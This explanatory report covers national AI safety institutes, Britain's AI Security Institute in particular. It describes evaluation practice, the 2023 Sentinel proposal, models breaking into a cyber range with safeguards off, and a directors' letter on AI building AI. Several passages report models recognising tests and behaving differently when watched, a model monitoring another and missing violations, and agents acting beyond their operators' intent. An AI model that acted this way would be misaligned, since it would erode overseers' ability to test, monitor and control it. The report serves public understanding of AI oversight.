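# National AI Safety Institutes: Their Mandates and the Limits of National and International Coordination

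## What AI safety institutes are and what they are asked to do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan followed in February 2024, and by late 2024 seven jurisdictions had an institute or something close to one. Their names vary and keep changing, but they do recognisably the same kind of work. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), the American body has also dropped "safety" from its title, and the French one is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests that the institutes may be the first design for an AI governance body that several governments have adopted in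 similar form.

AI safety institutes have a narrower remit than the word "safety" might suggest. They keep to the most advanced models and the large harms these might cause, while questions about AI in medicine or schools mostly stay with the ministries already responsible for those areas.

### Frontier models

Those models are general-purpose, meaning the same one can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as capabilities advance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by what systems can do and declines to set a threshold of size or computing power. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because an institute has to choose which models to test before it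 has measured what they can do. AISI has used training compute as a rough guide, though its staff concede that this could miss dangerous systems.

Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. New capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and nobody, including the developers, understands the models' inner workings well. Much of what anyone knows about a new model's dangers therefore comes from testing it.

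### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, gives the clearest account of how evaluations are done.

An evaluation starts with a risk. AISI gave priority to chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on people and society (such as manipulation of beliefs), and systems that act on their own in ways that escape human oversight. If the risk is an attack on a power grid, evaluators work out how a skill the model might have, such as writing certain kinds of code, could lead to that attack. They call this risk modelling, and it guides the rest of the evaluation. For example, if the expected attacker is a beginner, the prompts have to read like a beginner's,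 and AISI suggests taking them directly from records of beginners using AI systems.

Of the tasks used to test models, sets of questions take the fewest resources. A second model grades the answers against a rubric written by specialists. Evaluators can test hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists may also probe a model by hand, which allows more depth but less breadth. In a human uplift study, people attempt a carefully chosen harmless task with the model's help, and the evaluators compare their results with those of people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments want to know about misuse, but they are slow.

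Tests also become saturated, meaning that every strong model scores near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest cyber range (a practice network for attacks) that AISI had built.

Next, the institute needs access to the model. This is easy once the model is on sale, but by then the public has it too. Institutes therefore most value pre-deployment testing, meaning evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. This requires the company's cooperation and more access than a customer gets. AISI's staff ask for both the version the company intends to release and a "helpful only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also want to be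 able to turn the safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk regularly with the company's own testers.

With that access, evaluators can run the model with and without its safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from it. Testing without safeguards shows roughly what a determined attacker could get after breaking through them, while testing with them shows how hard they are to break. A company could pass one test and fail the other, which is presumably why AISI has a separate team for safeguards and has published guidance on evaluating them, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. For its hacking tests, AISI also gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters, conditions that its *Incident Report* of August 2026 calls "deliberately permissive".

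Evaluators also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, a step they call elicitation. They rewrite prompts, give the model software tools, or let it try repeatedly. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. But evaluators who tune their prompts on the same questions they later score will overstate what the model can do, so AISI uses separate questions for tuning and scoring.

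A raw score means little without a baseline. A model's score of 10 per cent on a hard chemistry test might be poor if trained chemists score 90 per cent, but alarming if they score 5 per cent. Evaluators compare the model with experts, novices or earlier models, depending on the risk they are assessing.

The last step is the report, which the company needs early enough to fix problems. Because time is usually short, AISI wrote its methods and even a draft report before the model arrived, and tested in tiers. A light automated round takes one to two weeks, and worrying results lead to slower manual work that can take several more weeks. Deciding what to make public is harder. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favours openness about the purpose and method of a test, but would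 withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards.

AISI's staff wrote that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Evaluations can therefore show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they cannot establish that it is unable to. When evaluators find nothing, they may have tested the model poorly or run out of time, or the model may have behaved differently because it was being tested.

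### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked at the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in 2024 and sorted their work into three functions, all of which involve evaluation.

Research is the largest task, at least in Britain and America, and it is mostly practical. For example, the AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with that of closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Such estimates can help ministers judge how long a dangerous ability might stay inside a few companies.

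Standards work turns what the researchers learn into guidance for other people. In early 2026 the American center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for public comment on NIST AI 800-2, a draft about how to run automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as a step towards voluntary adoption. Most institutes only develop standards, which means finding good practice and writing it down. Araujo and colleagues distinguish this from setting a standard, which makes it official and sometimes enforceable.

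Cooperation means working with other institutes, companies and outside researchers. In 2026, for instance, institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers only existing automated tests, and leaves out attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and most issues specific to agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

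The IAPS scheme describes what institutes set out to do better than what they had done, since in 2024 only Britain had published much evaluation work. It is still a usable overview. The IAPS paper also defends the institutes' lack of regulatory power, arguing that a small technical body without it can hire specialists, move quickly and stay out of political fights, and that companies may talk to it more freely. It also gives the counterarguments: closeness to industry may weaken oversight, voluntary arrangements may reduce support for legislation, and a regulator with its own technical experts might write better rules.

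### Four bodies that an institute is not

The European Union's AI Office does some of an institute's work, including evaluations, and sits with the institutes in international meetings. But the CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that, unlike the national institutes, it is also a regulator that has to enforce the EU's AI Act. The overlap causes a lot of confusion in writing about the field.

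A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), produces agreed technical rules through a long process meant to include everyone affected. It doesn't test frontier models. The slowness of this process is one reason governments wanted AI safety institutes, which can also give standards bodies expertise and drafts.

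Members of the network of institutes use it to compare methods, while the laboratories and staff remain national. The network's founding purpose, set out in the Seoul Statement of 2024, was to promote "complementarity and interoperability" among institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms for doing so. The current members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

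A treaty body gets its authority from an agreement that binds states under international law. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual comparison, sends inspectors to check nuclear material in countries that have accepted its safeguards. Governments have created no similar inspectorate for frontier models.

### A ladder of powers

It helps to rank what a public body can do to a company, from the weakest power to the strongest:

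1. Ask for access. The company may lawfully refuse, so whatever the body gets is voluntary access.
2. Publish findings. The body tells the public what it found and leaves customers, investors and legislators to react.
3. Demand access. The law obliges the company to hand over a model, or information about it.
4. Penalise. The body can fine the company, or punish it in some other way, for refusing or for breaking a rule.
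5. Stop a release. The body can forbid the company to put a model on the market, or order it to withdraw one.

The powers from demanding access upward are binding. Most institutes have only the two below that, and these conflict somewhat, since a company may be less receptive to requests from an institute that has embarrassed it in public. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government helps even with requests, because companies that refuse can expect a law compelling them to cooperate. This is a plausible guess about companies' motives, but it is untested in their paper. Being part of government does not guarantee cooperation, however. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) passed on reports in September 2026 that both companies would keep new models from AISI.

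A country's AI safety institute may have little power while another department of the same government has much more, so the institute's limits do not always reflect those of the government as a whole.

Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, an institute can test the model without anyone's permission. But a government can no longer withdraw the model, because no one can recall the copies. A government that wants to stop such a model has to act before publication, when it still depends on the developer for access unless it has the power to demand access.

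### Why coordination is in question

A few companies in a few countries build the frontier models, and people nearly everywhere use them or suffer from their misuse. Most governments therefore face risks from systems whose makers they cannot summon, and those makers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. Most governments also cannot easily check the systems themselves. When Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries from public documents, most did relatively well at setting up institutions and worse at technical evaluation and verification, and fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The assessment is not meant to be read as a ranking. Governments could share this work, but the countries best placed to share have interests of their own. China, whose companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, is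 outside the network, and NIST (2026) announced in February that the American center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" inside it.

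## The 2023 case for a British laboratory as an international hub

In June 2023, five months before Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a more ambitious national laboratory, which would test frontier models and grow into the technical core of an international regulator. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, put their names to the paper, which Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues wrote for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. It argued that Britain should build the laboratory first and bring in other countries afterwards. Several governments have since shared the aim of making a national body the centre of international work on AI safety, which can be called the hub ambition.

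### The plan for Sentinel

Blair and Hague gave the laboratory the placeholder name Sentinel. Its staff would develop ways to interrogate, interpret and contain the most capable models. They would keep Britain and its partners close enough to the frontier to judge, for example, whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years. They would also help coordinate a slowdown in capabilities and look for new kinds of AI that would be easier to understand and control than large language models, which companies seemed to be favouring too heavily.

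This is a wider job than the testing and guidance that most institutes do today, and it would need a lot of money. The report doesn't propose a budget, but its benchmark is DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, which had spent about £1 billion a year before its 2023 merger with the rest of Google's AI research. The report argues that having no laboratory would be better than having one too poorly funded to matter globally. The laboratory would hire and spend as freely as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder that escapes much of the usual bureaucracy. A technical expert would run it, perhaps the head of a leading company's lab. Some of the money would come from winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

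The plan for Sentinel is vaguest on access to models. Companies "could pledge" to hand over their models' code and other details, perhaps encouraged by an offer of public data to train on. They might later be legally required to do so "if the approach achieves international buy-in". International law could also make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size, and companies might have to run Sentinel's evaluations before supplying their strongest models to member governments. Sentinel would therefore probably have started with voluntary access and gained binding powers only after other countries agreed to them.

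The proposal loosely compared Sentinel to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Within five years, Sentinel would become the "brain" of a regulator that would do for AI what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Allies could join without paying a premium, and Britain would promise not to use membership as leverage in other negotiations. The proposal advised Britain to "launch the effort now and invite others to join". Britain would also set up its own AI regulator alongside the laboratory, since nobody yet knew which rules would work and finding out was a research problem. A forum post by a member of the team, *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, states the national interest more bluntly, calling new institutions for safe AI Britain's "real competitive advantage".

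### From Sunak's speech to Bletchley Park

The government already had a similar idea. On 12 June, the day before the report came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". He promised £100 million for an expert taskforce and a global summit later in the year. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation* presented his pitch as a bid to host a future global regulator.

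The published report therefore cannot have prompted the speech, or the taskforce, which the government had announced in April. Blair and Hague set out in detail an idea already current in Whitehall and asked the government to take it much further. Some of what followed matches their advice. They had wanted the taskforce's head to report directly to the prime minister, and the government gave Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, a direct line to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Blair and Hague may have influenced that decision, or a small circle of advisers may just have been thinking alike.

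Hogarth's team, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, started with little AI expertise. According to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), the science and technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants in June but only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team's researchers had more than 50 years' experience between them, and by the end of October they had 150, according to Hogarth (2023). Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, joined the advisory board, as did the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

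The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*. A smaller group of governments and companies made pledges about pre-deployment testing. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

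The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised that the institute would make Britain "a global hub for safety research", but said it was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for release decisions. In five months, the government had narrowed its ambition from making Britain the home of regulation to making it a hub for research.

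### Four premises

The argument for a British hub can be set out as four claims, all of which appear in the Blair and Hague report in some form:

1. Governments lack the expertise to regulate frontier models.
2. To get it they need public computing power, high pay and access to the models.
3. The first country to build this expertise gains influence over international rules.
4. Britain has the talent and standing to be first.

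The claims about expertise and its cost would justify a laboratory in almost any rich country. The hub ambition depends on the other two.

The taskforce's figures support the claim that government knew too little. Blair and Hague added that official advisers had missed transformers, the design behind large language models, and their use in such models until ChatGPT was headline news. But Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, disagreed in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He had worked with government for seven years and served on the AI Council, an advisory body that Blair and Hague wanted to dissolve, and he was "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise. Public money was already funding research centres for trustworthy and responsible AI. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute,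 also rejected the criticisms of the institute. According to Digital Watch's *UK Research and Innovation review calls for reform*, a later official review praised the institute's science but found that it needed a clearer purpose and stronger delivery.

The two sides seem to mean different things by expertise. Britain had plenty of machine-learning researchers, but Blair and Hague were right on the narrower point that very few people inside government had worked on the largest models, which mostly came from companies.

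Pay was less of an obstacle to recruitment than one might expect. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that recruits had offers of ten times as much to stay in the private sector, yet ten had already joined. The AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Now called the AI Security Institute, it has since passed 100.

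AISI's funding is £66 million a year, about a fifteenth of the DeepMind benchmark and perhaps too little to be worthwhile by the report's standard. But testing models costs far less than building them, and the billion-pound figure makes more sense for the part of Sentinel's mandate that involved inventing new kinds of AI. Computing power was a more reasonable worry. Britain had 1.3 per cent of the combined capacity of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, and Blair and Hague wanted 30,000 specialised AI chips for researchers, while the government planned 3,000. AISI now has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

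A government can't simply buy access to models in the same way, because the companies decide whether to grant it. The UK government acknowledged at the start that the institute's work would depend on this access. Expertise seems to help in getting it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) noted that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But the reports of September 2026 about OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that an institute can lose access gained this way.

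Britain's early start brought it influence. A week after the summit, two of its organisers gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda. Emran Mian, a senior official, said the head start was attracting foreign researchers and helping Britain form partnerships with countries that wanted to do the same work. Britain also supplied the secretariat for Bengio's report, and other governments later founded institutes of their own.

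But while Britain influenced the agenda and what a government AI body looks like, it had little influence over rules. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration created no formal obligations. Binding rules were taking shape elsewhere. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, pointed out that the planned American institute would issue technical guidance to regulators and that the European Union was proceeding with its AI Act. Britain had nothing equivalent, and Clark suggested that it was already behind. Mian disagreed, saying that Britain was moving very quickly on safety and its existing regulators had the powers they needed.

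Blair and Hague had also expected the US government to hesitate to do such research itself, which would have left Britain with less competition. But shortly before the Bletchley summit began, the US confirmed that it would create its own institute. Britain now had a competitor, though it still had a few months' lead in hiring.

The case for Britain relied heavily on DeepMind, whose headquarters had drawn exceptional researchers to London. Yet according to the same report, British AI depends too much on DeepMind, a single American-owned company. Its researchers are useful to a British laboratory only if the laboratory can hire them away, and their presence in London gives Britain no control over the company's models.

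The other doubt was about Britain's size. According to NCC Group's *News reaction* (2023), someone asked Sunak in Washington that June whether Britain was too small to be the centre of AI regulation. TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame* reported, with some scepticism, that he saw an advantage in being a "mid-sized country" that others could trust. This is a fair argument for a country that hosts meetings or acts as a neutral tester, but a weaker one for a regulator, which has to make large companies and larger countries comply.

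The Tony Blair Institute later became less hopeful about British AI development. Its director of science and technology policy, Jakob Mökander, called the chances of competing with the United States and China slim and thought Britain should aim to lead in adopting the technology, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. A country can test models without building them, so weak prospects for British development don't refute the case for Sentinel, but they do leave Britain with less to bargain with.

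### Objections to the report and to the policy

Published responses to the report mostly did not discuss its international plans. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* led with Britain's reliance on DeepMind and the proposal to wind down the Turing Institute's functions. Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* praised the "bold recommendations" and the criticism of the Turing Institute, but it is not a neutral source, since the report acknowledges help from the investor Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital.

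The most direct criticism of the hub idea came from an unnamed blogger. *Blair and Hague step into the AI debate* (2023) calls the proposals "too state orientated" and the idea of making Britain a centre of AI safety "geopolitically unrealistic". The post is a weak source because it begins as one morning's impressions and then quotes Google's chatbot Bard at length, including Bard's false statement that the report ignores the misuse of AI. However, more experienced people made similar objections to the government's policy over the following months.

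One objection was that other countries would not necessarily follow Britain. Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee that the United States could ignore Britain or Canada acting alone, "and it always will", and that the two should have combined their expertise early. Blair and Hague did, though, want Britain to pursue diplomacy alongside the laboratory, by seeking common principles with every country, including China, and pushing for a United Nations framework on the most urgent dangers, with possible bans on capabilities such as self-replication.

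Blair and Hague did not explain how a British laboratory would become an international regulator. CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency are awkward models, because governments agreed to create them before there was a laboratory or an inspectorate to join. They offered Sentinel's members shared knowledge and staff, but did not describe any votes or other formal say in how it would be run. The plan was also circular, because Sentinel needed access to models to build the expertise that would win other countries over, but could compel access only after winning them over. By 2024 the AI Safety Institute's leaders were planning a network of institutes, and the institute wrote that no country could tackle the problem alone.

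Another objection was that the plan relied on AI companies for advice, secondments and perhaps Sentinel's first director, even though Blair and Hague warned that firms controlling advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. They did want developers to report very large training runs, and computing providers to check who their biggest customers were. They also proposed a code of conduct to limit the industry's influence over its regulators, but insisted that it must not be onerous.

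Lawrence feared that leaving large technology companies in control would amount to "autocracy by the back door". Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the same hearing that Britain risked repeating the concentration seen in search engines and cloud computing. His company releases open models, so it had a commercial interest in the matter. Alex Davies-Jones, then a Labour shadow minister, said big technology companies should not be "dictating" policy to government, PoliticsHome reported.

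On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter objecting to who was taking part in the Bletchley summit. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated it, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO. They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks, and complained that the companies building frontier systems were shaping the rules for those systems. They gave examples of present harm, including an algorithm that fires a worker, a loan decision based on a postcode, and predictive policing. They asked for the communities most exposed to such harms to have an equal say, both at the summit and in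 the work that followed.

Several of these harms come from public authorities, which is a problem for any plan that relies on the state to protect the public. As the summit opened, ARTICLE 19's *UK*, a statement from a group that campaigns for free expression, called on the government to roll back its own mass surveillance systems. Sentinel's design doesn't address this problem. It included lawyers, economists and philosophers, but gave unions and affected communities no role in the laboratory.

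Computer Weekly reported Sunak's defence that extreme risks were nothing to lose sleep over yet but would be very serious if they materialised. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that people had "massively oversold" the split between present and future harms, and that civil society groups had attended the summit. Clifford described a demonstration there in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class. These replies deal fairly well with the complaint that the summit ignored present harms, but do less to meet the demand for an equal seat.

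### Expertise first

Defenders of the British approach can answer that an international body founded in 2023 would have had no experts to draw on. Blair and Hague argued that a government cannot regulate what it does not understand and cannot predict, and the same would apply to an international regulator. Clifford also said that the UN's processes "traditionally take a long time", and the organisers wanted Bengio's scientific report within six months, before the next generation of models arrived.

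Bengio's report is evidence against part of this reply. The participating countries were to nominate its experts, mostly academics, and its chair worked in Montreal. Britain provided a small secretariat. An international body could therefore have found people to review the science without waiting for a national laboratory.

Hands-on testing, by contrast, takes people who have worked with the largest models, and in June 2023 the responsible British department had one such person. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which governments would probably be reluctant to give to an international staff. For this kind of work the defenders have the stronger argument, and national teams had to come first or at least grow alongside any international body. That is a reason for several countries to build teams quickly, but it doesn't give any of them a claim to be the hub.

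## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the 2023 plans, tests frontier models for the British government but has no legal power over the companies that make them. This seemed tolerable while the leading companies mostly cooperated. In 2026 several AI agents did things their operators had not intended, and AISI lost early access to new models for a few weeks. Ministers, MPs and outside experts then began to debate whether the institute could keep relying on the companies' goodwill.

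### Mandate, money and staff

The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers track the technology's development, evaluate dangers to national security and public safety, and look for ways to reduce them. These include safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (limiting the harm a model can do if alignment fails). The researchers also advise policymakers and share findings with allied governments.

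AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to ministers. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament and could redirect or close it in the same way. The reporting line may be changing. By October 2026 the government had a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office, though AISI's website still named the science department.

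AISI's budget of £66 million a year is small compared with those of the companies it tests, and it pays its staff less than they do. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has still recruited well. It announced an office in San Francisco in 2024, and its staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience improves the tests, but some of them may be evaluating their former employers.

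AISI has the power to ask companies for access and to publish what it finds. Companies benefit from agreeing because, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and ruled out work on freedom of speech and bias. Ministers argued that unless people trusted the government to deal with such dangers, they would not adopt AI and the economy would not benefit.

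The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. The renaming came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The timing suggests that American views may have driven the renaming, but the evidence is circumstantial.

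Some people feared that "security" would come to mean only protection against criminals and hostile states. Kyle addressed this in a letter to Parliament, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI still studies such risks, including loss of human control. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It has also begun studying ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

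No comparable public body has taken on bias. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credits the government with important steps on national security, but describes a patchwork of regulators that nobody coordinates. It cites software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The government had two months to respond but had not done so by 17 November.

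### Hacking tests and Zero Energy

Many of AISI's most prominent results in 2026 concerned hacking. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably finish, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows more than fivefold in a year. In test results AISI published in May, the newest models were well ahead of the trend.

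AISI uses cyber ranges, or practice networks, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which single tasks do not show. The model has to get into a network, move from one machine to another and gain more control at each step. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security.

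The hardest of them is Zero Energy, which imitates a better-protected company. Designers of hacking exercises normally plant a weakness, so there is always a solution. Zero Energy has no planted weakness, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its designers had considered the likely attacks and reviewed the network's security, and the test was whether a model could find a way in that they had missed.

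AISI gave the task to three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

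AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The head start is the more serious of these two problems because the range was meant to test whether a model could get into the network on its own. The results also do not show how OpenAI's models compare with those of its competitors, which AISI expects to test later.

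Even so, the jump from no successes to success in every completed run is large, and a real attacker could afford many attempts at $50 each. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. AISI needs a harder range, because results on this one do not distinguish between the two best performers.

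The caveat about safeguards is less reassuring because users could remove them from an open-weight model, and AISI found that such models now trail closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. If that gap holds for attacks on whole networks, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy could appear within about half a year of GPT-6 Astra's release. This is an extrapolation, and the gap may be wider for long attacks than for the tests AISI used, but it has been narrowing.

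### Persuasion and shared software

The AI Security Institute's largest published study of people is about persuasion. The institute and its academic partners published it in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models, and the researchers measured how much the participants' opinions changed. They used 19 models and 707 issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

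Tailoring messages to each person and using bigger models both had fairly small effects on how persuasive AI was, although many people had worried about them. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These methods worked largely by getting the models to fill their answers with factual claims, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

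This is somewhat bad news for regulators, because a small group with a modest model and some skill at training could get much of the effect. But people paid to discuss politics with a chatbot probably give it more attention than most voters would, so the effect on an election could be much smaller.

AISI also writes software for other testers. Its main product, Inspect, is a free framework for building evaluations. A user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them and a method of scoring, and Inspect runs the test and records what happened. AISI released it in 2024. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations.

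Inspect may be the closest AISI has come to the 2023 ambition of becoming a hub. Governments could use it without recognising Britain's authority, and institutes that build tests in the same framework can rerun each other's work. Their results may still not be comparable, because two teams can choose different prompts or give a model different tools. A flaw in the framework could also affect many institutes at once.

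The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles two years of results for the public. But the institute's research agenda omits details of its work on dual-use science, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. Outsiders can therefore judge its hacking tests much better than its work on topics such as biological weapons.

### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a four-page warning about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day and published the letter that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Liam Byrne MP, 2026) gives a transcript.

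The directors wrote that AI was already helping to build its successors and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, AI agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more of this research, which may produce still more capable AI, though the primer gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

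AISI's evaluations take between a week and several weeks, so if models improve much faster, its staff will have less time to test each one and to develop safety measures. The directors concluded that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain" about this.

They were firmer about present safety methods, saying that these have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes this passage. It also attributes to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those are Prime Minister Burnham's own words, and they go a little further on this point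 than the passage he was reading.

Some of the letter's figures appear in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on an unsigned German blog. According to the post, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of AISI's runs, although the evaluators had tried to disguise the tests. When the model checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19 per cent of known violations, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The blog misdates the letter's publication by a day, which is a reason for some caution about these numbers.

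If they are right, they help to explain the directors' concern. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and developers are beginning to rely on models to supervise other models. AISI can measure both problems itself, but it depends largely on what companies choose to tell it about the pace of their internal research. Byrne raised a related problem with Burnham, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

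### The October measures

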